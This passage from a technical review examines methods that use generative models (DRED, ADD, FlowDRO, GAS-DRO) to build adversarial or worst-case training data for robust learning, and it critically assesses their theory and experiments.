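The table shows the percentage of test levels that the trained agents solved. The edge cases have two to five times less moss than the training levels, and half of them also have more lava. The large levels have nine times the area.

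| Training levels | New levels of the same kind | Edge cases | Large levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 512 originals, equally often | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| The 512 originals, by prediction error | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| Random levels | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| ACCEL | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| ACCEL, starting from the originals | 57 | 41 | 13 |
| DRED with random edits instead of a VAE | 89 | 80 | 34 |
| DRED | 95 | 87 | 46 |

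ACCEL's agent scored an average of 0.66 higher on the levels it trained on than on the original levels, where the maximum score is 1. Garcin and colleagues conclude that it had learned to solve a different task.

The version of DRED with random edits differs from the version of ACCEL that starts from the original levels only in that it introduces generated levels gradually. This raised the share of new levels solved from 57% to 89%. Using a VAE raised it to 95%, but the difference in average solved rates between the two versions of DRED was not statistically significant. Most of the protection against irrelevant levels thus came from continuing to train on the original levels, and the learned generator added less. The task also favours DRED, because Garcin and colleagues designed it so that drifting away from the original levels would do harm, and ACCEL does not aim at any particular set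 of levels.

If a program can draw new levels from the intended distribution, an adversary can select from those levels without a learned model. One method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by keeping the levels with the highest estimated regret. Another method in the paper also edits the levels at random, which brings back the risk that they drift from the intended distribution.

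### Steering a diffusion model towards regret

Chung and colleagues use a generative model in a different way. Their method, ADD, pays the adversary for regret and adds a bonus for variety, measured by the entropy of its distribution Q over levels. The entropy equals a constant minus KL(Q || u), where u gives every level the same probability. The bonus is therefore a price τ on the exclusive KL, and the best response is again an exponential tilt:

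q\*(e) = u(e) exp( regret(π, e) / τ ) / Z

In the maze experiments, τ was 0.2, so a level with a regret of 0.72 is exp(3.6), or about 37, times as likely as a level with no regret. Because u covers every possible level, not just a training set, the tilt can favour levels that nobody has built.

To draw samples from q\*, Chung and colleagues first train a diffusion model on 10 million random levels. At each denoising step, the model estimates the direction in which a noisy level becomes more probable. ADD adds to this the direction in which the estimated regret rises, multiplied by 1/τ:

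∇ log q\*ₜ(eₜ) = ∇ log uₜ(eₜ) + (1/τ) ∇ regretₜ(π, eₜ),

where t is the denoising step and eₜ is the noisy level. The diffusion model itself stays fixed while the agent trains. This avoids PAIRED's problem of a generator that gradually narrows to a few kinds of level.

Like DRAGEN, ADD needs a learned predictor because the simulator provides no gradient. Its predictor, the environment critic, predicts the distribution of scores that the agent might get on a level. The estimated regret is the average of the best 15% of these scores minus the average of all of them. If the agent scores 0.9 in a fifth of its attempts and zero otherwise, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. If it always fails, the estimate is zero, whether or not the level is solvable. The method therefore favours levels that the agent sometimes solves and, like DRED, overlooks solvable levels that the agent cannot yet solve.

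On the 12 test mazes, agents trained with ADD solved 85% on average, compared with 72% for ACCEL. With the steering turned off, ADD's agents solved 63%, about the same as agents trained on random levels, so the diffusion model alone brought no benefit. ACCEL uses many attempts only to evaluate levels, and the agent doesn't learn from these. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's training so that both methods updated the agent the same number of times, the two tied at 72%. Full training took about 56 hours with ADD, 48 with random levels and 100 with ACCEL.

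They also trained a simulated two-legged walker on rough terrain. Random levels were too hard for the agent to learn much from, and ADD's regret adversary produced progressively easier ones, which an adversary that minimizes the score would never do. Agents trained with ADD had the highest average reward on all six test terrains. Their overall average was 149.6, although a walker that reaches the end gets more than 300.

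The diffusion model's main contribution to ADD is to keep the levels varied. It does not make them realistic, because it was trained only on random levels. Nor does it make them solvable. When Chung and colleagues steered the same model towards the lowest scores instead of towards regret, it produced mazes with no path to the goal. A model trained on real levels could replace it in the formula and discourage irrelevant levels, as DRED's VAE does, while regret discouraged impossible ones, but Chung and colleagues did not try this.

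A better nominal model would help only if the steering did not overpower it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2025) builds partly on ADD, but its aim is cooperative. It designs layouts, such as those of warehouses, in which teams of robots perform well. With strong steering, the critic's signal dominated the diffusion model and few of the layouts were valid. The method therefore projects each design onto the set of valid layouts.

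Estimating regret also remains difficult. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no tight bound on the error of their estimate, and that the critic always lags slightly behind the agent. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with environment size. They propose a new estimate and a generator that receives feedback more often. Together, these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

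## Worst-case data made by a learned transport map

DRAGEN and the Wasserstein adversaries described earlier run a separate search for the worst case from each new example. A transport map replaces these searches with a single function T, which takes any example x and returns a harder version T(x). Applying T to all the data turns the nominal distribution P into a new distribution Q. A neural network for T is a generative model that starts from real data instead of noise and is trained to raise another model's loss.

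### Why a map can replace a distribution

For a fixed model, the map solves

maximize over T: E_P { ℓ(θ; T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖² / (2γ) },

where a larger γ makes movement cheaper. This stands in for a search over distributions:

maximize over Q: E_Q ℓ(θ; x) − W₂²(Q, P) / (2γ)

Here W₂² is the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. A map from P to Q is one way to move that mass, so its average squared distance is at least W₂², and no map can achieve a higher objective value than the best distribution.

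The two problems are equivalent only if some map also achieves the least cost. Such a map may not exist if P consists of separate points, because a map sends each point to only one place. For example, if all of P is at zero, no map can send half of it to −1 and half to 1. Brenier's theorem guarantees a least-cost map if P has a density, meaning that its probability is spread out rather than concentrated on single points. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem to prove that the two problems have the same maximum and that a solution of either gives a solution of the other.

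The density matters less for reaching the maximum than this argument suggests. Xu and colleagues also show that when movement is penalized, each point of a finite training set has its own best destination, if one exists, so a map on those points already reaches the maximum. Splitting a point can help when overall movement is capped instead, for example by letting an adversary move one thousandth of the probability a long way. The more practical reason to assume a density is that T is then also defined between the training points, where a network can learn it.

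A trained map turns a new example into a worst-case one in a single pass. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026) contrast this with point-by-point methods, which must compute gradients through the classifier for every new example. The map can also produce any number of worst-case samples if a second generator supplies its inputs by turning noise into ordinary data. One established exact method instead confines the worst case to the training points and needs a transport plan with an entry for every pair of them, or a million entries for 1,000 examples.

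But the map does not change which distributions the adversary may choose. The best T(x) is the point that a separate search from x would find. A perfect map would therefore still multiply x by 1/(1 − γa) for the quadratic loss discussed earlier, and turn the matching sensor readings (1, 1) into (2, 1). If a learned map gives more realistic results, the reason must be the limits of the network or the space in which the map works.

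### FlowDRO

FlowDRO, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds T from several blocks. Each block is a network that assigns a velocity to every position and time, and an example moves by following that velocity from time 0 to time 1. The motion can run backwards, which makes the map invertible. FlowDRO trains one block, passes the data through it, and trains the next block on the output. Small blocks need less memory than one large network. Unlike a GAN, FlowDRO needs no second network to score its output. The computation grows in proportion to the number of examples.

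Training the blocks in sequence also allows more movement, because each block is penalized only for the distance it adds. Three moves of length 1 in the same direction incur a total penalty of 3/(2γ), whereas a single move of length 3 incurs 9/(2γ). Three blocks with γ = 10 therefore allow about as much movement as one block with γ = 30.

Xu and colleagues first used FlowDRO to attack fixed classifiers. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Three blocks moved the 192-dimensional codes of a pretrained VAE, which then decoded the results into images. They compared FlowDRO with two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that computes a separate pixel change for each image. One version limits the overall size of the change to an image, and the other limits the largest change to any pixel. All the attacks made the same average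 squared change to the pixels.

| Test images | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| PGD, limit on overall size | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| PGD, limit on largest change | 41.6% | 10.5 |
| FlowDRO | 24.2% | 32.3 |

Part of this advantage is expected, because an adversary with one limit for the whole dataset can make larger changes to the images that are easy to push across a class boundary. Xu and colleagues prove that the best such attack always does at least as much damage as the best attack with an equal limit on each image. As with NatADiff, the errors also include cases where the attack has changed the object itself and the classifier correctly names the result. Such cases are more likely if FlowDRO's changes are more meaningful than PGD's, as Xu and colleagues say they are.

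In Xu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the map moved 16-dimensional codes from an autoencoder, and some digits gradually turned from 0 into 8 while keeping the label 0. Most of the movement took digits from the edge of one class to the edge of another, where a short move raises the loss a lot. They also propose using the map to protect privacy, by altering an image so that a classifier can no longer identify the original digit. Turning a 0 into an 8 serves that purpose, but it produces a false label when the image is used to train a classifier.

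FlowDRO can also train a classifier by alternating two or three updates of the map with one update of the classifier. Xu and colleagues compared this with the point-by-point method from the 2017 paper on certified robustness, giving both methods about the same training time on digits. They attacked the test images with PGD. The classifiers trained with FlowDRO made clearly fewer errors under strong attacks. They were only slightly better under weak attacks, which changed an image by less than about 20% of its size, and in one CIFAR-10 test they were no better. Resistance to PGD is weak evidence of robustness to the larger shifts that DRO is usually meant for.

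In this experiment, the map acted on pixels for digits and on VAE codes for CIFAR-10. The digit version used a separate map for each class. Separate maps do not protect labels as separate generators did for Stutz and colleagues, because a map for 4s is trained only to raise the loss on 4s and may do so by turning them into 9s.

### Moving the data and training the model together

Finding the best map before every update of the model is slow. A method from 2025, whose main steps also appear in *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift*, updates both at once. It keeps a movable copy vᵢ of each training example xᵢ, which starts at xᵢ. In each round, the copies in a batch take one step,

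vᵢ ← vᵢ + η { ∇ℓ(θ; vᵢ) − (vᵢ − xᵢ) / γ },

where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the copy. The loss gradient pushes the copy towards higher loss, and the other term pulls it back towards the original. The model takes one ordinary training step on the same copies. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to predict where each copy has gone, by minimizing ‖T(xᵢ) − vᵢ‖². It can start learning before the copies have settled.

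In this method, the model never trains on the network's output. The network allows the moves to be reused on new data, but it does not limit the adversary. It can also reproduce the moves inaccurately. If two similar examples move in opposite directions, minimising squared error pushes the network's prediction towards a point halfway between them, where the model's loss may be low.

The convergence proof for this method assumes that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate, and that the worst-case objective has a finite lower bound. It also assumes that each example has a single best destination and that

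½ ‖gradient‖² ≥ μ × (best value − current value)

everywhere, for some μ > 0, where the gradient and the values are those of the penalized loss that the copy is climbing. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It rules out places other than the best destination where the gradient vanishes and a copy could get stuck.

Under these conditions, and with suitable step sizes, the method needs on the order of ε⁻² rounds to find model parameters at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is at most ε. Making ε ten times smaller takes up to a hundred times as many rounds. The method reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best model or even a local minimum. Papers in this area use "global" convergence to mean that the method reaches a stationary point from any starting point.

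The condition on destinations holds automatically only when the penalty on movement is large enough. Suppose the loss curves upwards by at most 1 in any direction and its gradient changes at a rate of at most 1. At γ = 0.5, the condition holds with μ = 1/γ − 1 = 1. At γ = 0.9, μ falls to 0.11, and the bound on the number of rounds is about 28 times as large. When γ is 1 or more, the condition has to be assumed. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the large shifts that users of DRO often care about.

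Zhu and colleagues prove convergence to stationary points by assuming instead that adding a large enough quadratic term makes the loss convex in the model's parameters. This assumption holds for many neural networks with smooth activation functions. But their basic method must nearly solve the adversary's problem before each model update, and they again need a strong enough penalty on movement to guarantee that this inner search converges quickly.

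The bounds can be pessimistic. In a small regression test with 200 points in the plane, the 2025 method converged in 751 rounds at γ = 0.5 and in 640 at γ = 1, although the bound grows with γ. Solving the adversary's problem fully in each round gave the same solution at γ = 0.5, but took 1,078 gradient evaluations for the data instead of 751. With other step sizes, the method also converged at γ = 2, and the points moved farther from their starting positions as γ grew.

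In the image experiments, both this method and the classifiers worked on VAE codes. For handwritten digits, the codes had 32 dimensions and the adversary moved 1,000 training examples, with γ = 8. For CIFAR-10, the codes had 256 dimensions and the adversary moved 2,000 examples. Training used random batches and momentum, which the proof doesn't cover, but the gradients still shrank steadily. The learned map also worked on test images not used in training, and moved them much as it moved the most similar training images.

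The test digits that changed most looked more like another class when decoded back into images, and the original classifier often gave them a new label. The photographs also changed in recognizable ways, not just by gaining noise. These experiments show that the method can find and reproduce high-loss images. They assessed convergence and the appearance of the resulting images, but not whether the trained classifier performed better on new data.

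Zhu and colleagues tested their maps on CIFAR-10 features, the internal representations that a network computes from an image. The learned map gave a good starting point for a further search on each example, which reduced the computation needed to find worst cases. However, a moved feature vector does not come with an image, so nobody can check by eye whether a real photograph could have produced it.

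### Whether short moves are plausible

*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* argues that the transport cost itself keeps the worst case plausible. The adversary may raise the loss only by moving data a short way, and a map can preserve much of the data's structure, such as dependence between variables or patterns in space and time. Squaring the distance penalizes a few absurd changes more than many small ones, because one move of length 10 adds as much to the transport cost as a hundred moves of length 1.

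The tutorial's simplest example fits this argument well. If the loss is the value of the first feature, the best map adds γ to that feature for every data point. Because every point shifts by the same amount, the correlations don't change. But the shift can still break a rule, such as one requiring two sensors to agree. With γ = 1, the matching readings (1, 1) and (3, 3) become (2, 1) and (4, 3), which are still perfectly correlated but no longer match.

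The tutorial also tests the idea on investment portfolios of six funds holding American, foreign and emerging-market shares, bonds and gold. A flow model learned the distribution of daily returns and generated ordinary scenarios. The adversary then moved these scenarios to hurt the portfolio, while the portfolio adapted. Raising γ from 0.01 to 10 gave the adversary more freedom and shifted the generated returns further towards losses. The portfolio trained with γ = 0.1 did better on later data than those trained with smaller or larger values.

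Working out the adversary's best move shows how little it knows about markets. The loss depends only on the portfolio's total return, so the adversary lowers each fund's return in proportion to the fund's weight w in the portfolio:

new return = old return − γ k w,

where returns are in rescaled units and k is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for all six funds. Suppose that the portfolio holds only the fund of large American companies. The adversary lowers that fund's return and leaves the fund of small American companies unchanged, although the two usually fall together. The flow model learned this dependence from the data, but it only supplies the starting scenarios and has no say in where they go.

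The tutorial's stress test cannot reveal the problem because it subtracts 0.1 percentage points from every fund's daily return. The weights in each portfolio add up to 1, so every portfolio also loses 0.1 points a day, and their ranking hardly changes. A test in which some funds fell much more than others would better show whether training against the adversary had prepared the portfolio for a real crisis.

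Whether a short move is plausible therefore depends on the space, and neither pixel space nor latent space guarantees it. The earlier image experiments showed that a small pixel change can leave the data manifold and that a short move between codes can cross into another class. Distance in the latent space also does not measure how common a code is. A code at the edge of the region that the VAE has learned incurs the same penalty for moving a given distance outwards or inwards, although the outward move is more likely to decode into nonsense. FlowDRO and the 2025 method move codes instead of pixels, so they can produce only images that a decoder trained on real data can generate. But neither method includes a term for how probable a code is, so only the penalty on movement keeps the adversary near the codes of real images.

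## Diffusion models and VAEs limited by their own training loss (GAS-DRO)

A penalty on movement does not depend on which images or codes are common in the real data. GAS-DRO, short for DRO with a generative ambiguity set, replaces the penalty with a limit on how poorly a generator can fit the training data. Wen and Yang let the adversary choose any parameters for a diffusion model or a VAE that keep the model's training loss within a budget.

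Write Q_ψ for the distribution of the examples that a generator with parameters ψ produces, and J(ψ) for its reconstruction loss on the training data. The training problem is

min over θ of { max over ψ of E_{Q_ψ} ℓ(θ; x) }, with J(ψ) ≤ ρ

Here x is a complete example, including the value the predictor should predict. Unlike P-DRO, GAS-DRO trains the predictor on examples the generator produces, so it can add new kinds of data.

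Wen and Yang first tried the idea with diffusion models alone in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025). Their 2026 paper extends it to VAEs and, in principle, to any generator whose training loss bounds the likelihood.

### What the training loss controls

Because the losses of diffusion models and VAEs bound the negative log-likelihood, they also bound the inclusive KL from the data to the generator, up to terms that the adversary cannot change. This gives Wen and Yang's main lemma:

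KL(P || Q_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + M + C

For a diffusion model, J is the denoising loss. M is the average KL between a fully noised training example and the pure noise from which generation starts, and is close to zero if the forward process adds enough noise. The constant is

C = d log( √(2π) σ₁ ) − H(P),

where d is the number of dimensions, σ₁ is the noise level at the final denoising step and H(P) is the entropy of the data. For a VAE, J is the reconstruction term of the loss, M is the term that keeps the codes close to p(z), and C is −H(P). The adversary changes only the VAE's decoder and leaves the encoder frozen, so M stays the same.

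These constants make the budget hard to interpret. Suppose the data follow a one-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator's loss is its exact negative log-likelihood. Even a perfect generator has a loss of 1.42, the entropy of the data. A budget of 1.52 therefore allows a KL of 0.1, enough to shift the generator's mean by 0.45. If the same data are recorded in units ten times as large, the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and a perfect generator's loss falls to −0.88, so the same budget allows a KL of 2.4.

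Nobody knows the entropy of real data, so users cannot convert ρ into a KL divergence and have to tune it for each task. Wen and Yang set ρ to 0.015 for electricity data and 65 for handwritten digits. The lemma also concerns the distribution from which the training data were drawn, whereas the algorithm estimates J from the training examples. A generator that memorized a few hundred examples could have a low estimated loss and still cover the rest of the distribution badly.

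### Training the generator and the predictor

In each round of training, the generator takes several steps to raise the predictor's loss, then produces a new dataset for the predictor to train on.

The generator has to raise the loss without exceeding its budget. GAS-DRO combines the two aims by maximizing

E_{Q_ψ} ℓ(θ; x) − μ J(ψ),

and adjusts the multiplier μ as it goes:

μ ← max{ 0, μ + η ( J(ψ) − ρ ) }

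When J exceeds the budget, μ rises and the generator's training shifts back toward fitting the real data. When J is below the budget, μ falls and training shifts toward exploiting the predictor's weaknesses. P-DRO's coefficient τ, by contrast, stays fixed throughout training. But μ can adjust slowly. In the electricity experiments η is 0.01, so if J were 0.025 against a budget of 0.015, ten updates would raise μ by only 0.001. The starting value of μ then largely determines how strongly the budget restrains the generator.

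The generator also needs to know how to change its parameters to raise the loss. Wen and Yang use policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning. They treat each denoising step as an action and the predictor's loss on the finished example x₀ as the reward:

∇ E ℓ(θ; x₀) = E { ℓ(θ; x₀) ∇ log Q_ψ(x₀, …, x_T) }

The probability of a whole denoising path is easy to compute, although the probability of the finished example is not. Each step adds Gaussian noise to a mean m_ψ(xₜ, t) that the network predicts, so

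log Q_ψ(x₀, …, x_T) = −Σ ‖xₜ₋₁ − m_ψ(xₜ, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant.

An update raises the probability of a path more if the path ended in an example with a higher loss. The update uses only the value of the loss, not its gradient, so the adversary works even if the predictor is not differentiable.

In their experiments, Wen and Yang use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more stable variant. It draws paths from a reference generator and weights each by the ratio r of its probability under the current generator to its probability under the reference. The generator then maximizes the average of

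min{ r ℓ, clip(r, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) ℓ },

where clip replaces a ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit, and κ is 0.4. For a path that leads to an example with a loss of 2, the expression grows from 2 to 2.8 as r rises from 1 to 1.4, and then stops growing. The generator therefore gains nothing by making any path more than 1.4 times as probable as it was under the reference, though nothing forbids a larger ratio.

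For the electricity data, the reference is a diffusion model trained in the ordinary way on the original training set. The adversary receives the predictor's loss only on examples that this model generates. To save computation, Wen and Yang tune only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps. Little noise usually remains by then, so the adversary can change an example's details more easily than its overall shape.

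In the workshop paper, Wen and Yang first trained the predictor on real data for 100 epochs. They then ran 15 rounds. In each round, they updated the generator for ten steps, generated a new dataset and trained the predictor on it for two epochs. They therefore trained the predictor only on generated data for the last 30 epochs, which P-DRO avoids, so the budget on J matters more here.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

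Wen and Yang prove one theorem about the adversary and another about the whole method. For the adversary, suppose that J never exceeds some limit J̄ and that the step size η is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of multiplier updates. Then, with the predictor fixed,

(highest expected loss within the budget) − (average expected loss found) ≤ max(ρ, J̄) μ₁ / √K,

where μ₁ is the starting value of the multiplier. The average KL from the data to the generator is at most ρ + M + C, plus a term that also shrinks as 1/√K. Both bounds are necessary, because a generator that ignored its budget could easily satisfy the bound on the loss.

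The proof assumes that the generator solves its penalized problem exactly before every update of μ, which a neural network taking a few gradient steps doesn't do. The number of updates, K, is also small in practice, and with K = 10 the factor 1/√K is still 0.32.

The theorem about the whole method concerns φ(θ), the predictor's expected loss under the worst generator within the budget. This function can have sharp corners where one generator replaces another as the worst, so the proof uses a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope:

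φ̃(θ) = min over θ′ of { φ(θ′) + β ‖θ − θ′‖² },

where β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the predictor's parameters. If the loss is also bounded and its slope is limited, then with high probability

average of ‖∇φ̃‖² ≤ 4β Δ + V₁/√n + V₂/√H

Here Δ is the adversary's error from the bound above, n is the number of examples generated in each round, H is the number of rounds, and V₁ and V₂ are constants. When the gradient of φ̃ is small, an approximately stationary point of φ lies close to θ. As with the transport maps, such a point is not necessarily the best model.

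The generator may also be unable to represent the test distribution with the highest expected loss. Suppose it can come within a Wasserstein distance Γ of every possible test distribution, and that the loss changes by at most L for each unit of movement in the data. This limitation then adds at most LΓ to the amount by which the adversary underestimates the worst expected loss, or at most 0.1 when L = 2 and Γ = 0.05. The bound holds only if the budget is large enough to allow the generator that comes closest to the worst distribution.

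### How much unrealistic data fits within the budget

Wen and Yang argue that constraining J keeps the adversary's distributions consistent with the real data. But J measures only how well the generator reconstructs real examples and doesn't evaluate the new examples it produces.

A short calculation, which does not appear in Wen and Yang's papers, shows how much room this leaves. Let R be any distribution of unrealistic data, and let the generator mix it with the real distribution:

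Q = (1 − a) P + a R

Q gives every real example at least 1 − a times its probability under P. The ratio P/Q is therefore at most 1/(1 − a), and

KL(P || Q) = E_P log(P/Q) ≤ −log(1 − a).

This bound does not depend on what R contains. Chan and colleagues' result is the special case in which the extra probability is placed on a single point. A KL allowance of r lets the adversary set a to at least 1 − exp(−r). The table shows the effect on a predictor with an average loss of 0.2 on real data and 5 on the unrealistic data.

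| KL allowance | Share of unrealistic data | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 2.09 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 3.23 |

With an allowance of 0.1, the unrealistic data make up 9.5% of the examples but account for 72% of the expected loss. A generated dataset of 438 sequences would contain about 42 unrealistic ones, and much of the predictor's training would go toward fitting them.

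GAS-DRO constrains the training loss rather than the KL divergence, but in theory this makes little difference for a diffusion model. If the diffusion process has many small steps and the loss is weighted so that it bounds the likelihood, a network that perfectly denoised data from Q would have a loss on the real data at most KL(P || Q) above the lowest possible loss. A sufficiently flexible diffusion model could therefore include the unrealistic data without using more of its budget than the calculation suggests.

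Any realism GAS-DRO achieves must therefore come partly from other features of the method. The network's architecture makes some outputs hard to produce. The generator starts from a model that already imitates the real data, and a few small updates cannot change it much. Clipping removes the reward for large changes, and the examples that guide the updates all come from the original model. If that model never produces anything like R, R's high loss has no effect on the updates.

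These restraints conflict with the result on expressiveness, where the ideal is Γ = 0. A network that can imitate every possible test distribution can probably also imitate many impossible ones, so its architecture offers less protection. Wen and Yang did not test which restraint matters most, for example by keeping the budget but removing the clipping or the pretrained start.

### Forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity

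The main experiment uses hourly records of carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide that power stations emit per unit of electricity. Wen and Yang trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. They tested on 14 other datasets of 312 sequences each, covering California in 2021 and 2022, and Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2024. The predictor was a small recurrent network that forecasts the next value from a window of past values.

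They compared GAS-DRO with six other methods. Diffusion augmentation trains the predictor on samples from an ordinary diffusion model, with no adversary. The KL method reweights the training sequences, and the Wasserstein method perturbs them. For P-DRO, they replaced the language model with the diffusion model used in GAS-DRO. The errors in the table are mean squared errors. They did all the training on one graphics card.

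| Training method | Average error | Error on the worst dataset | Training time (seconds) | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO with a diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 | 12,239 |
| GAS-DRO with a VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 | 5,849 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 | 434 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 | 11,576 |
| Diffusion augmentation | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 | 417 |
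| KL | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 | 417 |
| Wasserstein | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 | 417 |
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 | 33 |

GAS-DRO with a diffusion model had a lower error than all six other methods on each of the 14 datasets. It cut the average error by 64% relative to ERM and by 29% relative to DRAGEN, the next best method. Every method uses the same predictor architecture, so GAS-DRO needs no extra computation after training.

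Diffusion augmentation without an adversary lowered the average error from 0.0450 to 0.0271, about three fifths of GAS-DRO's total reduction. Wen and Yang credit the rest to distributionally robust training, but some of it may come from fresh data, because GAS-DRO's predictor received 15 different generated datasets while the augmented predictor trained on the same one for all 30 epochs. Training a predictor on 15 fresh datasets from the ordinary diffusion model would separate the two effects.

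The ERM predictor also did badly where the data had hardly shifted. California in 2022 was the closest test dataset to the training data, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.024, yet ERM's error there was 0.0183, almost four times GAS-DRO's 0.0047. With so few training sequences, extra data may help simply by preventing overfitting. The other methods may also have benefited from longer training, since they continued from the shared starting model, which appears to be the ERM predictor.

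The KL method, which only reweights existing sequences, lowered the average error by 36%, even though it cannot create a Queensland sequence out of Californian ones. Its tuned budget was 4 nats, enough to put all the weight on eight of the 438 sequences.

The Wasserstein distance between datasets did not reliably indicate their difficulty. Queensland in 2021 was the farthest from the training data, at 0.31, and GAS-DRO's error on it was 0.0186. Queensland in 2023 was closer, at 0.20, but had the highest error of all, 0.0509. The distance does not measure which changes matter to the predictor.

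Wen and Yang also corrupted the test data in three ways: with Gaussian noise, with smooth Perlin noise, and by replacing 30% of each sequence with a constant. They did not include P-DRO in this comparison. GAS-DRO had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 cases. The exception was California in 2022 with Perlin noise, where DRAGEN's error was 0.0111 and GAS-DRO's was 0.0117. When a constant replaced part of each sequence, GAS-DRO's average error across the datasets was 0.0174, compared with 0.0278 for DRAGEN and 0.0782 for ERM.

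The papers report no direct check of whether the generated sequences were realistic. Each sequence contains both the past values and the value to forecast, so the adversary can raise the loss by attaching an implausible next value to an ordinary history, much like giving an image a false label. The low test errors suggest that such sequences did not dominate training.

### Choosing the budget and the generator

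The average error across the test datasets was lowest at a budget of about 0.015. With a smaller budget, the generator stayed too close to the Californian data to prepare the predictor for other regions. Wen and Yang report that with a larger budget, the predictor became over-conservative because it guarded against irrelevant distributions. The constraint on J therefore affects the result, although the calculation above shows that it cannot guarantee realism by itself.

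Wen and Yang chose a budget of 0.015 because it gave the best average performance on "all validation datasets", but they do not describe those datasets. If those datasets included regions outside California, the choice used information that someone with only Californian data would not have. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison may still be fair, but the absolute errors could be lower than a user would get by choosing the budget from the training data alone.

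Larger diffusion models gave lower errors. Reducing the network's width by a quarter raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0171 and the worst error from 0.0509 to 0.0544. Halving the width raised them to 0.0178 and 0.0608. Wen and Yang take this to support their result on expressiveness.

The VAE doesn't fit that explanation as well. It has only two convolutional layers in each half and encodes each sequence as just two numbers. Yet its average error, 0.0168, was almost as low as that of the largest diffusion model, and its worst error, 0.0463, was the lowest of all. It also needed about a quarter of the training time and half the GPU memory. Because its decoder has only two numbers to vary, it can produce a much narrower range of sequences. This may have kept the adversary from generating harmfully extreme ones, as one would expect if the architecture itself helps keep sequences realistic.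 But the VAE and the diffusion models differ in many other ways, so this single comparison can't establish the cause.

### Handwritten digits

For the image experiment, Wen and Yang used the VAE version of GAS-DRO, with codes of eight numbers. They trained a classifier on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested it on 10,000 other MNIST digits and on 7,291 digits from USPS, where the handwriting is more cursive. They also tested it on corrupted versions of both test sets, with milder corruptions for USPS. The table gives accuracy in percent.

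| Test images | GAS-DRO | DRAGEN | KL | Wasserstein | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 85.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 83.1 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| MNIST, Perlin noise | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 67.2 |
| MNIST, part covered | 62.1 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| USPS, original | 71.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| USPS, Gaussian noise | 70.8 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
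| USPS, Perlin noise | 66.9 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.0 | 57.1 |
| USPS, part covered | 50.6 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 42.4 |
| Average | 71.5 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 62.0 |

GAS-DRO was the most accurate method on all four USPS tests, by four to seven percentage points. On MNIST it was the most accurate only with Gaussian noise. KL, Wasserstein and ERM all did better on the original digits, DRAGEN did slightly better with Perlin noise, and both DRAGEN and Wasserstein did better when part of the image was covered. GAS-DRO was 0.3 points less accurate than ERM on the original digits, so it was only slightly over-conservative there.

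DRAGEN and GAS-DRO used the same VAE design, and Wen and Yang conclude in their conference slides that GAS-DRO's advantage comes from its ambiguity set, not from a better generator. The shared design rules out architecture as the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required an adversary, because it has no classifier trained on ordinary VAE samples. The augmented classifier, which averaged 66.2%, was trained on images with a little Gaussian noise instead.

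The training images also came from a narrower source than the theory describes. Wen and Yang encoded each training image, changed its code by at most 0.25, and decoded the result with the adversary's decoder, rather than drawing codes freely from p(z). This probably helps keep the labels correct, because the reconstruction loss compares the output with the original image and so penalizes a decoder that turns the code of a 4 into a 9. A search over codes with a fixed decoder, as in the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, has no such check. An untidy 4 close to the boundary could still cross it, and Wen and Yang do not report how often labels changed.

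Both experiments were small. The digit classifier had a single hidden layer of eight neurons and worked on images of 14 by 14 pixels. ERM reached only 85.6% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, whereas standard image networks exceed 99%. The results include no measure of variation between runs, although both GAS-DRO and P-DRO involve random sampling and P-DRO varied widely between runs in its original tests. Neither experiment shows how the method would behave with a large classifier, detailed photographs or many classes.

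### Using the same set for decisions

A forecast often matters only because somebody acts on it, and some errors lead to worse decisions than others. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies the diffusion ambiguity set to such problems. A predictor forecasts demand, an optimizer uses the forecast to choose an action, and training minimizes the cost of that action under the worst generator within the budget. The adversary therefore generates situations in which the forecast leads to a bad decision, even if the forecast is not far off.

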